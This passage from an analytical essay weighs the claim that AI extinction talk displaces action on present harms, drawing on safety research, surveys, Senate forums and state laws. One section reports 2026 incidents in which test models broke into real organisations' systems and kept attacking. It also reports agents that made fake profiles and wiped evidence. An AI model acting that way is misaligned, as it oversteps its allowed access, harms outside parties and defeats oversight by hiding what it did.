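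That scepticism was easier to hold in 2023. Models have advanced so far since then that 5 percent looks much too low for the first factor. Kristian Lum, who works on AI ethics, warned in May 2023 that her field would lose credibility if it kept calling language models snake oil. The second factor is as hard to estimate as before, and most of the disagreement should now be about that factor.

### Acting before the damage

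Scientists first suggested in the late nineteenth century that burning carbon could warm the climate, and took nearly a hundred years to reach consensus. Lovely argues that if AI keeps advancing at its recent pace, governments may not have decades to wait before acting.

This reply gives Raji's programme the most trouble because it challenges her tools as well as her agenda. Audits, accountability and remedies suit harms like a wrongful arrest, but they would be useless after an extinction because nobody would be left to sue or be sued. A legislature that waited for proof of that kind of harm would be too late to prevent it.

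But accepting that governments must act early leaves open which precautions work, a question Raji has written about. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares each of three problems from a well-known 2016 list by safety researchers with real failures. The list's first author was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

One of the three is "safe exploration", which means preventing a system from doing harm while it is still learning. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as she crossed the road, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber managers could already supervise operators, the obvious remedy, by reviewing how they behaved, but "rarely did so". Federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida two years earlier, the driver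 was able to override the car, a property that safety researchers call "safe interruptibility", but he had come to rely on the automation and did nothing.

Raji and Dobbe use IBM's Watson as their example of "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising a system when good feedback is scarce or expensive. A Texas cancer centre invested $62 million in a Watson-based system for recommending treatments. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it was trained on guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general for doctors to use. Raji and Dobbe add that Watson could not adapt when regulators approved a new drug in 2018 on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. They seem to imply that this helped end the project, but that can't be right, because the article they cite for its closure dates from 2017.

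For the third problem, unwanted side effects, they look beyond the finished system's behaviour to the people harmed in building it, such as badly paid workers who label disturbing images. They conclude that safety researchers focus too much on the developer's control over a machine and should check their theories against accidents, which are usually caused by a whole organisation.

Raji and Dobbe therefore have a partial answer on timing. Precautions fail too, often for mundane managerial reasons that nobody would guess from theory, and people can learn about those reasons by studying today's accidents. Their method depends on having accidents to study, though, and nobody could learn from an unrecoverable one. They also show that the 2016 list is incomplete rather than mistaken, since they found a real case of each of the three problems they tried. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in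 Technical Terms*, later applied the same approach to the International AI Safety Report.

### Whether "imagined" still fits in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into the computer systems of real outside organisations during tests of hacking ability.

To people who had warned about extinction, this looked like an early loss of control. In *AI models' breakout from human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it a "warning shot". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, wanted governments to prevent such episodes "rather than attempting to clean up the damage after the fact", which is the timing argument again. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* quotes the reporter Sam Schechner, who described the OpenAI case as one of the first real instances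 of a scenario safety researchers had long feared.

Others saw ordinary negligence. *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (Axios, 2026) blamed avoidable security mistakes, and *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (Michigan Public, 2026) attributed Anthropic's cases to human error. In *Going rogue*, Ahmed (2026) argued, as Raji might have, that talk of models "escaping" is convenient for their makers because it hides human responsibility. He quoted the researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which designer, deployer, client and user can each say that nobody yet knows who is responsible.

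Anthropic has held something like both views. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic revised this judgment in September. Researchers reran the most worrying model from points partway through its attack and edited the evidence it saw to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model generally continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now called the behaviour misaligned and reckless, and admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of anything so severe. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

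The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the outside world, but not why they kept attacking once they got there. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said in August that they were doing "exactly what human beings told them to do", but nobody had told them to attack real companies. The absence of independent goals is also less reassuring than it sounds. Lovely describes the fear that an advanced system will, without malice, pursue whatever goal it has and treat people as obstacles. A model that ignores signs of real damage in order to finish an exercise is doing this on a small scale. Anthropic's finding about oversight also does not cover a separate case from Britain's AI Security Institute, in which, according to Ahmed, agents created fake profiles and wiped evidence of what they had done.

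"Imagined" is therefore the wrong word for AI systems that harm outsiders without anyone intending it, though it is still fair for extinction. Extinction remains a forecast, and it is far more extreme than a break-in at a software company.

The incidents strengthen Raji's case for accountability. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have complained. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to its records and staff, more than most of the auditors Raji studied got, although Anthropic chose the investigator and negotiated the terms. The incidents also show a gap in any law that focuses on AI in use. The break-ins happened during tests that developers run before release, so a duty that begins when a product reaches customers would not have covered them.

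## Whether concern about extinction displaces action on present harms

In June 2023, three months before the Senate forum, Raji complained that a "sci-fi narrative distracts us" from tractable problems that people could start working on at once. Many critics made this displacement claim that year, arguing that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or action given to present harms. An essay in Noema warned that extinction talk "could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers". Buolamwini, Raji's co-author on the face-analysis audit, said ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts money and legislators' attention.

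The claim could be that concern about extinction reduces the public's worry about present harms, the time legislators spend on them, or the laws and money devoted to them. The public could keep worrying about biased software while senators spend their time on superintelligence, and senators could discuss both but legislate on only one. The best evidence is about public worry, which matters least to Raji's argument.

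### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group read nothing, while three other groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were all about AI as a threat to humanity, another's about its immediate harms, and the third's about its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

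Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows the estimated effect of reading the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some will reach statistical significance by chance. An asterisk marks the effects that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for this.

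| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one number in the last three rows is negative, the sign expected if extinction talk displaced concern about present harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the result narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The June experiment asked more people the same question and found no such drop. Its participants also rated immediate harms as likelier than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In February, the extinction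 headlines made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm.

The study's title claims a little more than these numbers support, and some readers have gone further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

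A participant using a rating scale can give bias and extinction nine out of ten each without having to choose between them, whereas senators have limited time. The experiments also measured the effect of one short reading, not of years of coverage, and senators hear about AI from staff, witnesses and lobbyists as well as from the news. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), seems right to treat the result as evidence against distraction in individuals while leaving open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

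Extinction may be a poor way to hold the public's interest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on it have not kept people mobilised, and that concern rises when the message is about more immediate issues, such as jobs or mental health.

### Searches and grants

Figures from 2023 on attention and money don't show displacement either, though they are weaker evidence. Google searches for Raji, Buolamwini and groups such as AI Now were about as common after extinction warnings spread that spring as before, or more common. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, a one-standard-deviation rise in interest in existential risk lowers searches about Raji by an estimated 0.1 standard deviations, but the effect could well be zero (95% interval −0.38 to 0.10). For searches about copyright, however, the same model estimates a fall of about 0.3 standard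 deviations.

The model relies on the unlikely assumption that general interest in AI is the only cause the two kinds of search share. If a Senate meeting sends people to look up both Raji and human extinction, this will wrongly appear in the model as one subject increasing interest in the other. Searches for a critic may also rise because reporters want someone to disagree with the people predicting doom.

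Grants are a more direct measure of action on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years, following a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. That November ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million for work on current harms, but gave no timetable. Grants take months to arrange, so the August decision may reflect what the Ford Foundation thought the previous winter. Nobody knows what the foundations would have given without the extinction debate, which may even have prompted some of the funding.

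### What the Senate spent its time on

Miller records that after the opening session on 13 September, the forums covered innovation (24 October); the workforce, and high-impact uses (both 1 November); elections, and privacy and liability (both 8 November); transparency and copyright (29 November); and doomsday scenarios, and national security (both 6 December). One of the nine forums was therefore about catastrophic risk. It met two months after Raji's essay appeared, so the essay cannot have drawn on it.

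Schumer opened the doomsday session by giving each of the seventeen guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they assigned to an AI catastrophe, and their "p(hope)". Even there, part of the discussion was about deepfakes, and several guests argued that dealing with near-term problems would help prevent long-term ones. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes extinction risk seriously, said that the guests who put their p(doom) at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. His observation counts against the view that the industry was pushing the extinction story in the Senate. Two senators attended besides the hosts, compared with more than 65 who had gone to see Musk and Zuckerberg in September.

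Raji's own subjects also got a forum, on high-impact uses of AI. It covered face recognition, hiring, housing, medicine and audits in two hours, with sixteen people, including Narayanan and Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm. Several of those present told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, the face-recognition company, got a notable share of the time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, said there wasn't enough left for her to raise discrimination in banking again. At this forum, a vendor defending his product took time away from present harms, rather than concern about extinction.

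In May 2024 the four senators who had hosted the series, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap. They asked committees to support "commercial AI auditing standards", in a list with bug bounties and test environments. They wanted existing civil rights law to apply to AI and acknowledged "that some have concerns" about software that treats groups unequally. On long-term risk, they asked committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then develop a policy. Nearly all of this was encouragement to consider or explore something. The only large sum in the roadmap was at least $32 billion a year for research outside defence, a target set by a national security commission that Eric Schmidt, a guest at the first forum, had chaired.

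Discrimination and extinction thus got much the same treatment, while innovation got a budget target. This fits Raji's account of the first forum, where promises of abundance outweighed talk of extinction.

About a week later, thirteen groups, including AI Now, replied with a shadow report, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). They objected that the senators had pledged public money to AI development without committing to any binding protection, and that 41% of forum participants came from the technology industry. They also argued that whole subjects were missing, including AI's effects on immigrants and the environment. They quoted Raji on the lack of legislation: "There's nothing that's been passed, and the US is almost unique in that."

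Congress later acted on one of the roadmap's suggestions, which concerned a present harm. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Lawmaking on discrimination and on the most capable models moved to the states.

### What the states passed

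The first three measures in the table regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The others regulate the use of software to make decisions about people.

| Measure | Who it binds | Main duties | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
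| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | Obey the state's civil rights law when using AI | January 2026 |
| California automated-decision rules | Businesses above certain size or data thresholds | Give notice, and usually offer an opt-out or a human appeal | January 2027 |
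| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of decision software, whatever their size | Give notice, explain refusals, correct data, offer human review | January 2027 |

California and Illinois each have measures of both kinds, which counts against the simple claim that concern about extinction displaces action on present harms. But rules on automated decisions differ in reach. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules apply only where software substantially replaces a human decision, so a company can avoid them by having a qualified person review the output and make the final decision. Colorado's law also covers software that guides or assists the decision.

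Even so, Colorado's new law is a retreat from the state's 2024 act, which required developers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed that duty from February to June 2026, then repealed the act in May, before it took effect. The replacement bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and the governor signed it thirteen days after its introduction. The new law drops the duty of care and the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to the AI-written news site Machine Herald (2026).

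If software helps a landlord reject a Coloradan's application for an apartment, the applicant will now be able to get a plain-language explanation within 30 days, have factual errors corrected and ask a person to review the decision. The law gives applicants no new right to sue. The attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting. Measured against Raji's three remedies, the law provides a fair amount of redress but little accountability, and it requires no independent audit.

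### Who gets audited

The Illinois audits won't fill that gap. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the act as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. That requirement doesn't cover a company that sells hospitals a sepsis predictor or a landlord who uses a scoring tool. Lawmakers can require audits of ordinary software too. New York City has required independent bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023.

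Illinois, the first state to order yearly outside audits of AI companies, applied the requirement to the companies that most worry people concerned about catastrophe, not to the sellers of the systems Raji has studied. This is the best evidence for her side in the recent laws. It doesn't prove displacement, because without this law Illinois might have passed no audit law at all.

Raji has also helped shape policy on frontier models. She is listed, with many others, as an author of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after he vetoed an earlier safety bill. The report recommended outside assessment of frontier models and legal protection for the researchers who do it, both close to what she and her co-authors had proposed in *Outsider Oversight*. It also recommended incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which SB 53 adopted,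 but SB 53 doesn't require audits. Joint authorship doesn't show which passages are Raji's, but she evidently didn't think rules for frontier developers were a waste of time.

### Other explanations for inaction

James O'Sullivan makes the broadest recent restatement of the displacement claim in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for Noema. He argues that talk of superintelligence turns questions about corporate accountability and biased algorithms into abstract puzzles, and presents AI companies as humanity's reluctant guardians. In his reading, government policy has followed that talk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mentions civil rights and labour, but its strongest requirements apply to developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce whose mandate centres on extreme risks.

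The force of the duties is a better test than the number of topics, and on that test O'Sullivan has a point about the order. But Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive", and O'Sullivan's comparison doesn't show that its duties on discrimination would have been stronger if nobody had mentioned extinction. His argument has better support in Britain, where three of the four roundtables on risk at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms, which is reasonable for a summit, but only if those bodies and governments then handle them.

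Congress was already failing to act on present harms in 2022, when few legislators were talking about extinction. That year, a federal privacy bill cleared a House committee with wide support from both parties but never became law. Schumer also refused to bring antitrust bills aimed at technology companies to the floor, according to Friends of the Earth and its co-authors. In their shadow report, they blame industry influence and note that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $64 million on federal lobbying in 2023. That total covers every subject the companies lobbied on and doesn't show what effect the spending had.

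Colorado offers more direct evidence of business pressure. The Colorado House Democrats presented the new law as the work of a task force trying to balance business and consumer interests. After getting that law, businesses kept pushing. In October, technology, banking and other groups pressed the attorney general to revisit his draft rules, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted companies to have at least twelve months after the final rules before any duty applied. The attorney general had already said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that such a promise isn't binding.

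Party politics matters as well. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration has since singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" in a proposal against state AI laws, though Colorado had already repealed the ban when Sequeira (2026) described the proposal in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The Justice Department has also backed Musk's company xAI in its challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). But partisanship can't explain Colorado's repeal, which passed almost unanimously with Democratic sponsors.

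xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act in April 2026, a month before the repeal. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold by October. Musk had warned senators about civilisational risk at the first forum, so the lawsuit fits Raji's remark to Lovely that technology giants would prefer a distant danger. The lawsuit is much weaker evidence that concern about extinction displaces action on present harms, because xAI fought the act openly in court, and a lawsuit is just as effective whether or not anyone is distracted.
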